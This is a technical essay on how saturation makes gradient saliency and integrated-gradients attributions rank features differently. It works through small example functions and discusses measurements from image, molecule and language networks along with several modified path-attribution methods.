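| Linear model | Equals the gradient at the input | Yes | With suitable displacements | Ancona and colleagues for a zero baseline; other baselines derived from the IG formula |
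| ReLU network, path in one linear region | Equals the gradient at the input | Yes | With suitable displacements | Derived from a theorem by Sotoudeh and Thakur |
| F = h(w·x) | A multiple of w | Yes, unless h′ is zero at the input or averages zero along the path | With suitable displacements and the same exceptions | Formula from Chalasani and colleagues; rankings derived from it |
| Homogeneous network of degree k, zero baseline | 1/k times the gradient at the input | Yes | With suitable displacements | Hesse and colleagues |
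| Derivative i changes by at most Lᵢ per unit length | Within Lᵢ‖d‖/2 of the gradient at the input | For pairs with a large enough gap | For pairs with a large enough gap and suitable displacements | Derived from the IG formula |

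## How saturation makes the rankings diverge

One flat stretch in a function is enough to separate gradient saliency from IG. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan and colleagues use this example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function rises with a slope of 1 until x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so saliency is 0, and multiplying by the displacement still gives 0. On the IG path from a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average gradient is ½. Multiplying this by the displacement of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full increase from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) gives the IG score for this example as 2, but by completeness it must be 1.

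The example shows that gradients violate Sensitivity (a), since the only feature changed the output but scores zero. A ranking needs a second feature, so suppose x₂ adds 0.01x₂ to the output and also moves from 0 to 2. The gradient is then (0, 0.01), while the IG scores are 1 and 0.02. Saliency ranks x₂ first, although x₂ accounts for about 2% of the increase in the output. Both features move the same distance, so the disagreement comes entirely from the change in slope along the path.

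Both rankings are correct, but saliency answers the local question and IG the global one.

Saliency is also unstable at the edge of a plateau. As x₁ moves from 0.99 to 1.01, its saliency drops from 1 to 0 and it falls from first to last in the saliency ranking, while its IG score rises only from 0.99 to 1.

### Shared and uneven saturation

Saturation changes a ranking only if it affects some features more than others. Let rᵢ be the size of feature i's average gradient divided by the size of its gradient at the input. In a linear model every rᵢ is 1. If the slope has flattened by the time the path reaches the input, rᵢ is above 1. The IG score then has size rᵢ|gᵢdᵢ|, where gᵢ is the gradient at the input and dᵢ the displacement. Suppose that saliency ranks feature i ahead of feature j, and that none of these quantities is zero. IG reverses the order if

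rⱼ|dⱼ| / (rᵢ|dᵢ|) > |gᵢ| / |gⱼ|

When rᵢ = rⱼ, this is the earlier condition for a reversal by displacement alone.

If all the features reach the output through one flattening function of their weighted sum, every rᵢ is the same, so saturation affects them all equally. In the earlier sigmoid example, the slope fell by a factor of about 275 without changing the order of the features.

If the shared slope is exactly zero, every feature's saliency is zero, so saliency cannot rank them. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (Schwarzenberg and Castle, 2020) extends the ReLU example to two features by replacing x with x₁ − x₂. In its data, x₁ is a signal plus random noise and x₂ is the same noise alone, so the network subtracts x₂ to recover the signal. At (2.5, 0.5) the difference is 2, which lies on the plateau, so both gradients are zero. IG from a zero baseline gives 1.25 for x₁ and −0.25 for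 x₂.

Schwarzenberg and Castle approve of IG's score for x₁ on the plateau but object to its score for x₂, because x₂ carries no information about the target. If an attribution is meant to describe the network, however, the score for x₂ should not be zero, because the network subtracts x₂ and its output would be wrong without that step. The sizes of the scores are still hard to interpret. If the noise is 3 instead of 0.5, the input becomes (5, 3) and the output stays at 1, but the IG scores grow to 2.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂.

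As with a single logit and its probability, a flattening function at the output preserves saliency's order even when the network before it is nonlinear, as long as the function's slope isn't zero. It can still change IG's order if the features' relative slopes differ between the parts of the path where the function is flat and where it is steep, because the flat parts get less weight.

### When only one feature saturates

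In the next function, x₁ passes through tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, while x₂ has a constant slope:

F = 3 tanh(x₁) + x₂

When both features have the same value t and the baseline is (0, 0), their displacements are equal and can't affect the ranking. The gradient is 3/cosh²(t) for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Because the function is a sum of separate terms, IG gives each feature the change in its own term, which is 3 tanh(t) for x₁ and t for x₂.

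| t | Gradient (x₁, x₂) | Ranked first | IG (x₁, x₂) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.36, 1 | x₁ | 1.39, 0.5 | x₁ |
| 1 | 1.26, 1 | x₁ | 2.28, 1 | x₁ |
| 2 | 0.21, 1 | x₂ | 2.89, 2 | x₁ |
| 4 | 0.004, 1 | x₂ | 3.00, 4 | x₂ |

Saliency ranks x₁ first until t reaches about 1.15, where the slope of the x₁ term drops below 1. IG ranks x₁ first until t reaches about 2.98, where x₂ contributes as much to the output as x₁. The two rankings differ only between those values. Saliency changes its order first because IG averages the slope along the path, and that average falls more slowly than the slope itself.

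At t = 2, r is 6.8 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Saliency ranks x₂ ahead by a factor of 4.7, but this is smaller than the 6.8-fold difference in r, so IG ranks x₁ first. At t = 4, r for x₁ has grown to 186, but x₂'s gradient is about 249 times as large as x₁'s, so both methods rank x₂ first.

The two methods can therefore rank features identically even under heavy saturation. At t = 4 their rank correlation is perfect, but their scores differ greatly. By gradient, x₂ is about 250 times as important as x₁, while by IG it is only a third more important.

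### Slopes that appear late

The opposite failure occurs when a feature's slope is zero for most of the path and steep at the end. Let

F = 10 ReLU(x₁ − 0.9) + 2x₂

with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The gradient at the input is (10, 2), so saliency ranks x₁ first by a factor of five. The slope for x₁ exists only on the last tenth of the path, so its average is 1, and the IG scores are 1 and 2. IG ranks x₂ first.

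Here r is 0.1 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Saliency overstates x₁'s contribution so far, just as it understated the saturated feature's. It again correctly measures local sensitivity, since raising x₁ by another 0.1 would add 1 to the output, while raising x₂ by 0.1 would add only 0.2.

Numerical sums can also easily misestimate the contribution of slopes that appear late in the path, as in the earlier two-unit network. Here, a four-step right-endpoint sum gives x₁ a score of 2.5, which ranks it first, while a four-step midpoint sum gives it a score of zero.

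### Paths that are flat throughout

Averaging gradients along the path gives a nonzero score only if the gradient is nonzero somewhere on the path. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) contains an example with a ReLU unit that is off along the whole path from the baseline (−1, −1) to the input (0, 0). Raising x₁ to 2.1 would switch the unit on, so x₁ can affect the output, but saliency and IG are both zero for both features. With a smooth unit such as GELU, the gradients along such a path, and therefore the IG scores, are tiny instead of zero.

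IG therefore doesn't always solve the saturation problem, but its zero scores here are consistent with what it measures. The output is 0 at both ends of the path, so there is no change in output to divide among the features. A path that crossed the point where the unit switches on would give non-zero scores.

A second example, from *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025), needs no plateau. For (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, IG gives both features zero because both derivatives are zero wherever x₁ = x₂, which includes every point on the path. Cai and colleagues instead explain the result as opposing contributions that cancel along the path.

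Cai and colleagues recommend averaging over several paths to avoid the problem. Averaging wouldn't help in their own example if the paths are symmetric in the two features. Moving x₁ first gives scores of 1 and −1, moving x₂ first gives −1 and 1, and both scores average to zero again. Any method that satisfies completeness and preserves symmetry must give both features a score of zero here, because completeness makes the scores sum to zero and symmetry makes them equal.

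### The 2016 measurements on images

Small functions show how saturation can change a ranking, but how often this happens in trained networks has to be measured. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, the 2016 paper whose measurements led to IG, Sundararajan and colleagues took 30 random ImageNet photographs and multiplied every pixel value by a factor α that rose from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). At each value of α, they recorded the probability that GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image network, assigned to the photograph's top class.

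The curve flattened for all 30 images, and for most of them at around α = 0.2, when the image had a fifth of its full brightness. The upper limit of the softmax can't be the whole explanation, because the curve flattened even for images whose final probability was well below 1, and the logits flattened too.

They also compared the network's internal activations for each dimmed image with those for the full image, using straight-line distance and cosine distance, which depends only on direction. Both distances leveled off as α grew. In the deepest layer they examined, which has 50,176 units, the cosine distance was below 0.01 once α exceeded 0.6.

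That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because dimming the image in a ReLU network without biases multiplies every activation by the same factor. The cosine distance is then zero at every brightness above black, even though nothing saturates. The straight-line distance is more informative, because in such a network it would fall steadily until α = 1.

A flat output curve also doesn't prove that the two rankings differ. The slope of the curve at α = 1 is the sum of the gradient × displacement scores, which can be near zero because large positive and negative scores cancel. And if all the gradients shrink by the same factor, their order doesn't change.

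One photograph provides some evidence of uneven saturation. GoogLeNet classified it as a reflex camera with a probability of 0.9938. The pixel gradients were much larger in dim copies of the photograph than near full brightness, where they averaged almost zero. The highest-scoring pixels lay on the camera in the dim copies, and the region above the camera gained importance as brightness increased. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated that the network first recognises strong, distinctive patterns and then makes small adjustments based on weaker ones.

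In this photograph, as mentioned earlier, blacking out high-gradient areas beside and above the camera raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966. When the gradients were recomputed for the altered image, most of the highest ones still lay outside the camera. When a prediction is nearly certain, the highest remaining gradients can easily belong to pixels that had little to do with it.

Sundararajan and colleagues were surprised that an accurate network saturates so much, because saturated gradients are known to hinder training. They proposed that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink only after the network has learned the features well enough to place the input far from the decision boundary. They did not test this, but if it is right, saliency should be least reliable for confident predictions, and features with a late slope should be more common in inputs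 near the boundary.

### Molecules and words

The same researchers applied the scaling test to a network that uses a molecule's atoms and bonds to predict whether it will be active against a drug target. They scaled all the input features towards zero for about 25 active molecules, although the intermediate values don't describe real molecules. The output flattened only between α = 0.9 and 1, and the total gradient varied considerably along the path.

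Saliency uses only the slope at the input, so a short plateau at the end of the path affects it as much as a long one. IG averages the slope over the whole path, so a plateau covering the last tenth of the path gets a tenth of the weight.

For text, they trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to predict the next word in newspaper articles. They then scaled the embeddings of ten words in each of 20 random passages by α. In all but one passage, the probability of the next word began near zero, fluctuated at intermediate values of α and was flat near α = 1. In the exception, the next word was a placeholder for words outside the vocabulary, which had a substantial probability even at α = 0.

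The table compares the rankings for two sentences given to this network. The first is the earlier example "the shareholders claimed more", where the next word was "than" and Kendall's tau was 0. The second begins "and N minutes after the ual trading halt came news that the ual group", where "ual" is an airline company and N replaces a number. The network assigned the second "ual" a probability of only 0.0062. All scores are multiplied by 1,000 and ranked by absolute size. For the second sentence, the table shows the top four of the twelve words before the second "ual".

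| Predicted word | Earlier word | IG | Rank | Gradient | Rank | Size of IG ÷ size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| than | more | 660.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 3 | 730 |
| than | claimed | 189.0 | 2 | 5.4 | 1 | 35 |
| than | the | −181.4 | 3 | 0.7 | 4 | 260 |
| than | shareholders | −136.3 | 4 | −2.1 | 2 | 65 |
| ual | ual | 4.16 | 1 | 0.047 | 4 | 88 |
| ual | after | 1.98 | 2 | 0.068 | 1 | 29 |
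| ual | halt | −0.85 | 3 | −0.059 | 2 | 14 |
| ual | news | 0.44 | 4 | 0.051 | 3 | 9 |

For the second sentence, IG ranks the first "ual" highest, with more than twice the score of the second-ranked word. The gradient ranks it fourth by absolute size, or third by signed value. Sundararajan and colleagues present this as another case in which IG identifies the one word that strongly predicts the answer and the gradient doesn't. Overall agreement is still fairly high. The same four words lead both lists, and across all twelve words the two methods order 53 of 66 pairs the same way, which gives a tau of 0.61. Spearman's rho is 0.80.

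The last column shows how uneven the saturation may be. The researchers scaled each word's embedding by a weight that rose from 0 to 1. The signs and the single number per word suggest that their gradients are slopes with respect to these weights. If so, every word has a displacement of 1 and the column gives r. The values range from 35 to 730 in the first sentence. "More" has the highest, and IG ranks it first but the gradient ranks it third. In the second sentence, "ual" has the highest value of the four leading words. On this reading, the rankings disagree because saturation is uneven, as in the tanh example.

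Both sentences come from a type of network that transformers have largely replaced in language modelling.

### Evidence from newer networks

In 2023, Walker and colleagues reported a similar early rise for an ImageNet photograph. The logit went from 0 to 7.2 as α rose from 0 to 0.2, and the curve was much flatter after that. This is a single example, but it matches the pattern in the 30 images from 2016.

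Cai and colleagues found indirect signs of a long plateau in Swin, an image transformer. When they tested how useful the top-ranked pixels are, IG did about as badly as a random ranking and gradient × input. On ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, methods that use a baseline did better than those that don't. Cai and colleagues suggest that most of the path in Swin may be saturated, so that IG's evenly spaced samples mostly repeat the gradient at the input. The similar results for IG and gradient × input fit this explanation but don't establish it. Two rankings can both perform badly without resembling each other, and Cai and colleagues offer feature interactions as another possible cause.

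The clearest measurements of saturation in language models concern internal components, not input words. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined one connection between components of the 2019 model GPT-2 as it completed sentences with the right person's name. They moved the signal on this connection in a straight line between its original value and its value for an altered sentence. The gradient was close to zero on the first and last fifths of the path and varied only between them, so a single gradient at either end would have missed the connection. They used five steps, so the boundaries of the flat stretches are approximate.

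Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, identified a source of flatness in attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a text. Attention computes a score for each position and applies a softmax to turn the scores into weights. It then adds up the positions' value vectors, which hold the information to be moved, in proportion to those weights. For a score aⱼ with weight sⱼ, the derivative of the output logit z is

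∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where gₖ is the derivative of z with respect to the weight sₖ. If all the positions with substantial weights have similar value vectors, the differences gⱼ − gₖ are close to zero and the derivative nearly vanishes. Lowering one score shifts weight to another position that supplies the same information, so the output hardly changes. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

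Suppose three positions have values 1, 1 and 0 and scores 5, 5 and 0. The weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the output is 0.997. The derivative for the first score is 0.0017, but its average along a straight path from all-zero scores is 0.033, about 20 times as large. Saturation shrinks the derivatives for the other two scores by the same factor.

This saturation does not affect the values. The derivative of the output with respect to the first value is its attention weight, which has grown to 0.498 along the path. A gradient ranking that covers both scores and values will therefore favour the values. For input words, this probably lowers the rank of a word that mainly directs attention elsewhere relative to a word whose content the network copies.

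Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. They considered the most influential 1% of attention weights and counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and their gₖ values varied by less than 10% relative to the mean. Every input contained such cases, and the average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on these thresholds, which they chose to make the cases countable. They also confirmed the effect by ablation. Removing the two largest scores together changed the output by more than the sum of the changes from removing each one alone.

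In the three-position example, the output is flat because the first two values are equal. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes the problem as an easily saturated attention softmax, which doesn't quite fit this example. The slope of a softmax weight with respect to its own score is s(1 − s), which is greatest at s = ½. The first two weights are almost exactly ½, so the softmax still responds strongly to a change in one score.

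To address saturation, Edin and colleagues compute the softmax's gradient as if the scores were half as large, which gives less influential positions more weight. In the example, the weights become 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. This method changes the gradient at a single input, whereas IG averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

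## How the saturated part of the path affects integrated gradients

A feature can have a nonzero IG score even if the output is flat near the input, because IG also integrates the gradients from earlier in the path. The flat part can contribute to the score too, since the gradient there may not be zero. The output's slope along the path is the sum of dᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ over all features, where dᵢ is feature i's displacement from the baseline, and large terms of opposite sign can cancel. IG integrates each feature's term separately, so terms that cancel in the output's slope still affect the individual scores.

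A function with three features is enough to show the effect:

F = min(5x₁, 1) + 2 ReLU(x₂ − 0.2) − 2 ReLU(x₃ − 0.2)

On the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), x₁ alone raises the output from 0 to 1 in the first fifth. Over the other four fifths, x₂ raises the output at a rate of 2 and x₃ lowers it at the same rate, so the output stays at 1. The IG scores are 1, 1.6 and −1.6, so IG ranks x₁ last by absolute size even though x₁ produced the whole rise. Saliency also ranks x₁ last, with scores of 0, 2 and 2.

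IG's attributions are correct here. Setting x₂ alone to zero would lower the output by 1.6, and setting x₃ alone to zero would raise it by 1.6. Contributions from a plateau can come from real effects that offset each other or from erratic slopes that explain little about the prediction, and IG's formula treats both the same way.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues plotted the slope along the path and the size of the gradient for a photograph in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021). From α = 0.3 to 1, the slope was close to zero while the gradient stayed large. They suggest that each point on the path has close neighbours with much higher or lower class scores, so the output is steep in directions that the path doesn't take, of which an image with 150,000 values has a great many.

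### Splitting the path at 90% of the output change

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much the saturated part of the path contributes to IG. For each image, they found α*, the first point on the path where the output had completed 90% of its total change. They computed IG separately for the parts of the path before and after α*. The two sets of scores add up to ordinary IG.

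They did this for 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three image networks, with the logit of the labelled class as the output, a zero baseline and 200 steps. By completeness, the scores from the saturated stretch sum to a tenth of the output change, and those from the rest of the path sum to nine tenths. Completeness does not determine the sizes of the individual scores. The table gives averages over the images. The norm is the square root of the sum of squared scores, and a cosine similarity of 1 means that two sets of scores are proportional.

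| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split point α* | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Norm of saturated part ÷ norm of unsaturated part | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| The same ratio with the split at 99% | 1.57 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Cosine similarity, saturated part and full IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Cosine similarity, unsaturated part and full IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity between the two parts | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

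Miglani and colleagues attribute these ratios to the length of the saturated part of the path. In their example, the gradient is largest where the logit climbs but stays well above zero afterwards. For Inception-v3, the saturated part takes up 72% of the path on average.

The norm ratios probably overstate the difference between the two parts in a typical image. Ratios of 4 in one image and ¼ in another average more than 2, although neither part is larger overall. The cosine similarities for Inception-v3 would be consistent with a typical ratio below 2. These similarities also aren't independent evidence, because in any single image the part with the larger norm is always closer to full IG, unless the two parts point in exactly the same direction. Still, the result at the 90% split is the same for all three networks, and the low similarity between the two parts means that the plateau changes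 the relative sizes of the scores as well as their total.

Miglani and colleagues next tested whether the plateau's contributions are useful. They set pixels to zero in steps of 10%, once starting from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the ranking separates influential pixels from the others more clearly. To measure stability, they tried ten small random changes to each image and recorded the largest change in the scores, relative to the norm of the original scores.

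| | Unsaturated part | Full IG | Saturated part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, Inception-v3 (higher is better) | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| Removal, ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| Removal, VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |
| Change under noise, Inception-v3 (lower is better) | 0.534 | 0.571 | 0.671 |
| Change under noise, ResNet-50 | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.915 |
| Change under noise, VGG-19 | 0.597 | 0.712 | 0.896 |

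The unsaturated part did best on both measures in every network, and the saturated part did worst. The saturated part still carries some information about influence, since its removal scores are more than half those of the unsaturated part, and a ranking unrelated to influence would score about zero.

### Does the plateau make IG resemble saliency?

The plateau ends at the input, where saliency takes its gradient. If the plateau dominates IG, we might expect IG to rank features much as saliency does. Miglani and colleagues discuss saliency but didn't measure it, and their results support this inference only under further conditions.

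If the gradient kept roughly the same direction from α* to the input, IG would be close to gradient × displacement, and it would also match saliency's ranking if the displacements had similar sizes. The three-feature function behaves this way, since its gradient is (0, 2, −2) along the whole plateau. There is a little evidence that real networks do too. Using a single photograph of a house finch, Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the gradients at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with those at every other step of the path, and report that gradients along a path tend to correlate. But Smilkov and colleagues found that gradients can change sharply between images a person can't tell apart, so an average over hundreds of gradients may look little like the gradient at the input.

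A long plateau with sizeable gradients therefore makes IG more likely to resemble gradient × displacement. The similarity of 0.88 for Inception-v3 compares full IG with its saturated part, which is an average over most of the path, so it does not estimate how closely IG resembles gradient × displacement.

### Changing the weight of each stretch

Miglani and colleagues propose using only the unsaturated part of the path, which they call Split IG and later papers call Left IG. By the IG formula, stopping the integral at α* gives the same scores as ordinary IG for the input x′ + α*(x − x′), so Left IG explains the prediction for a faded copy of the image. For Inception-v3, that copy is on average only 28% of the way from the baseline to the original image, and the scores add up to 90% of the output change. Left IG misses anything the network responds to only at higher contrast, and the 90% threshold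 is arbitrary.

Integrated Decision Gradients, the method of Walker and colleagues, replaces the cut-off with a continuous weight. It multiplies the gradient at each point by the output's slope along the path:

dᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ × (dF/dα) dα

Gradients count heavily where the output rises steeply and hardly at all where it is flat. Walker and colleagues present this as an axiom, that a point on the path should contribute nothing if the output isn't changing there. The method doesn't satisfy completeness as defined here, although they say it keeps all of IG's other axioms, including that one. Summing the formula over all features gives the integral of (dF/dα)², which is 5 for the three-feature function, while the output rises by only 1. Linearity fails too, because doubling the output would quadruple the scores. Neither problem affects the ranking for a single output, but a falling output does.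 Where the output falls along the path, the weight is negative, so a feature that helped to lower the output gains a positive contribution.

Most of the useful gradients lie in a short stretch of the path, so evenly spaced steps waste samples. Walker and colleagues first measure the output at evenly spaced points, then place more gradient samples where it rose most. In their example, 31 of 50 samples fall in the first fifth of the path, and the resulting map matches one computed with 600 evenly spaced steps.

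On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, Integrated Decision Gradients beat IG, Left IG and Guided IG in all twelve combinations of three networks and four tests. In the deletion test on ResNet-101, IG scored 0.181, Left IG 0.148 and Integrated Decision Gradients 0.108. Lower scores are better in this test because the class probability should drop sharply when the top-ranked pixels are removed. In a separate comparison, uneven sampling alone improved plain IG's score from 0.167 to 0.146. If the samples are weighted for their spacing, IG approximates the same integral with even or uneven sampling, so some of the apparent harm from the saturated part of the path may come from taking too few steps where the output changes quickly.

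A method from 2026 moves the weight in the opposite direction. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, draw baselines at random from the straight path itself and average the IG scores. A baseline a fraction s of the way along uses only the gradients after s. With uniform sampling, the gradient at α therefore counts in a fraction α of the draws, and the average is

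dᵢ × ∫₀¹ α × ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

A single weighted sum gives these scores without random sampling. They add up to the function's output at the input minus its average output along the path, and this difference is small when the output rises early. For the three-feature function, the scores are 0.1, 0.96 and −0.96. The score for x₂ is 9.6 times the score for x₁, compared with 1.6 times in plain IG.

Kamalov and colleagues prove that if random noise disturbs the gradients along the path, uniform sampling cuts the variance of each score to a third. But it also shrinks the scores. When the underlying gradient is constant, as in the linear function they tested, the score falls to half its original value and its standard deviation only to 58%. The ranking depends on the noise relative to the score, which is then about 15% larger. Their method could still help if the noise is concentrated near the baseline,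 but they didn't prove this.

### Taking a different route

Instead of reweighting the straight line, Guided IG leaves it. Kapishnikov and colleagues wanted a path with as little total absolute attribution as possible, on the grounds that large positive and negative contributions which cancel are mostly noise. Finding the best such path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so they use a greedy procedure:

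1. Compute the gradient at the current point, starting from the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that haven't reached their final value, pick the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move only those pixels towards the input, and add their contributions to their scores.
4. Repeat until every pixel matches the input.

Pixels with steep derivatives move later, when their derivatives may have shrunk. The scores still satisfy completeness, as they do for any path from baseline to input. But the path now depends on the network, which breaks linearity. With input (1, 1) and a zero baseline, x₁x₂ + 5x₁ is steeper in x₁ throughout, so x₂ moves first and the scores are 6 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. For x₁x₂ + 5x₂, they are 0 and 6. Linearity would require the shared term x₁x₂ to contribute the same scores to both functions, but subtracting the scores for 5x₁ and 5x₂ leaves (1, 0) in the first case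 and (0, 1) in the second.

Each step of the path depends on the last, so software can't compute the gradients for one image in parallel. With n features, the path can be up to √n times as long as the straight line, or 388 times as long for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. It can also pass through images unlike any the network was trained on. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this by making the path pass through anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the straight line. They suggest 20 anchors as a default.

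The main test of Guided IG measured how well the scores separate pixels inside regions marked by human annotators from pixels outside, where 0.5 is chance. For an Inception network on ImageNet, Guided IG without anchors scored 0.712 and IG scored 0.655. An edge detector that ignores the network scored 0.610, so agreement with annotators is weak evidence about what a network uses. On 165 retinal scans, Guided IG scored 0.619 without anchors and 0.863 with 20 anchors, compared with 0.833 for IG.

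Removal tests give conflicting results for Guided IG. Walker and colleagues found that it beat IG at deletion on all three of their networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) found it worse than IG at deletion on all six networks in its fidelity table. Guided IG may also be numerically fragile. Singhi and Kumari noticed starkly different maps for the same image when they ran it on a GPU and on a CPU, and its scores changed more than IG's when they compressed the images.

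Other paths depend on the image instead of the network's gradients. Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy and sharpens it. Some methods use a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* splits the image into components and adds the structurally important ones first, without a generative model. None of these methods guarantees that the path avoids stretches where the network's output barely changes.

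### Dividing each step by squared gradients

IDGI, short for Important Direction Gradient Integration, keeps the path but changes how each step's output change is divided. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, start from the observation that a small step can be split into a part along the gradient g and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part leaves the output unchanged to first order, yet it gives individual features positive and negative scores that sum to zero. They call this part noise and drop it. The part along the gradient that produces the same output change ΔF is g × ΔF/(g·g), where g·g is the sum of the squared derivatives. Multiplying it by the gradient, feature by feature, gives each feature's score for the step:

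gᵢ² × ΔF / (g·g)

On a plateau, the change in the model's output, ΔF, is close to zero, so the features receive almost no attribution. Completeness holds exactly even with few steps, although Yang and colleagues acknowledge that linearity does not hold.

IDGI's formula no longer contains the displacement, which affects the scores only through the path. Within each step, IDGI ranks features by squared gradient, so the order matches saliency's at that point. In a linear model, IDGI's final ranking matches saliency's for every baseline. For F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ at (1, 2) with a zero baseline, IG gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 3 and 4, whereas IDGI gives them 4.85 and 2.15 and ranks x₁ first.

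As a result, IDGI can give a high score to a feature that doesn't change. If the baseline is (1, 0), only x₂ changes, and it raises the output by 4, but IDGI gives x₁ a score of 2.77 and x₂ only 1.23. Its scores also depend on the features' units, as saliency scores do. IDGI is therefore a poor choice for a loan application, or for any question about what a feature's change from its baseline contributed.

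Singhi and Kumari reran IDGI on ten image networks. Adding it to IG raised the insertion score on all ten, from 0.135 to 0.419 for Inception-v3. This score measures how quickly the class probability returns as the top-ranked pixels are revealed. On two related measures, adding IDGI made IG slightly worse for one network, and it lowered Blur IG's insertion score on three. They say IDGI is more sensitive to the step count because its derivation treats the output as linear over each step, which requires the output to change little per step. Myana and colleagues found that IDGI beat IG at both insertion and deletion on all six networks they tested. IDGI both ignores the plateau and drops the displacement, so these comparisons don't show which change produces the gain.

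Myana and colleagues propose a softer version, ERIG, which gives feature i the following share of each step's output change:

exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

Raising τ spreads the credit more evenly across features instead of concentrating it on those with the steepest slopes. The paper uses τ = 3. Across 100 ImageNet photographs, the features' shares of the credit were most even on the flat parts of the path and more concentrated where the output was rising. ERIG led on ranking-based tests by an average of only 0.44%, but its scores were about 47 times as stable as those of the next best method.

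Stability of this kind is easy to achieve, since equal scores for every pixel would never change. ERIG's shares are also never zero, so it fails Sensitivity (b). For F = x₁ with an unused second feature x₂, at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, ERIG gives x₂ a score of 0.42 out of a total of 1, although x₂ still ranks last.

Here are the methods applied to the three-feature function:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
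|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input, with signs | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| IG and Guided IG | 1 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 1 |
| Path-sampled IG, uniform | 0.1 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0.1 |
| Left IG, 90% | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| IDGI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 |

Guided IG matches IG because this function has a separate term for each feature, so every path gives the same scores. The last four methods rank x₁ first because they give x₂ and x₃ almost no credit, although removing either one alone would change the output more than removing x₁. Discarding the plateau therefore assumes that its opposing contributions are uninformative. The removal results suggest that this assumption usually holds for image networks, but I know of no reason to expect the same for tables or text.

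If the gradient is zero along the entire path, none of the weightings helps, and IDGI's formula divides zero by zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* gives the example of a ReLU unit that never switches on.

### Logit or probability

Miglani and colleagues used logits throughout. Taking the softmax probability as the output changes the weight of each stretch without changing the method. Let z₁, z₂, … be the logits and p_c the probability of class c. Differentiating the softmax gives

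∂p_c/∂z_c = p_c(1 − p_c), and ∂p_c/∂zₖ = −p_c pₖ for every other class k

The chain rule then gives the derivative with respect to a feature:

∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c × (∂z_c/∂xᵢ − Σₖ pₖ ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ)

The sum runs over all classes, including c. It is the average of the logits' derivatives, weighted by the class probabilities. With two classes and p the probability of the first, the second has probability 1 − p, and the bracket simplifies to (1 − p) times the difference between the two derivatives. Writing m for the logit difference z₁ − z₂,

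∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂m/∂xᵢ

As noted earlier, the factor p(1 − p) doesn't affect saliency's ranking. It can affect IG's, because it changes along the path. The factor is ¼ when p is ½, about 0.018 when m is 4 and about 0.0001 when m is 9. The next function makes the two outputs disagree:

m = 8 min(x₁, ½) + 10 ReLU(x₂ − ½)

With input (1, 1) and a zero baseline, x₁ raises m from 0 to 4 in the first half of the path, and x₂ raises it from 4 to 9 in the second. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.982 in the first half and from 0.982 to 0.9999 in the second.

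| Output | IG (x₁, x₂) | Ranked first | Gradient at the input | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference m | 4, 5 | x₂ | 0, 10 | x₂ |
| Probability p | 0.482, 0.018 | x₁ | 0, 0.0012 | x₂ |
| Log of p | 0.675, 0.018 | x₁ | 0, 0.0012 | x₂ |

IG and saliency agree if the output is the logit difference m and disagree if it is the class probability p. Each IG result is correct for its output, since x₂ added more to m than x₁ did, but x₁ produced nearly all of the increase in p.

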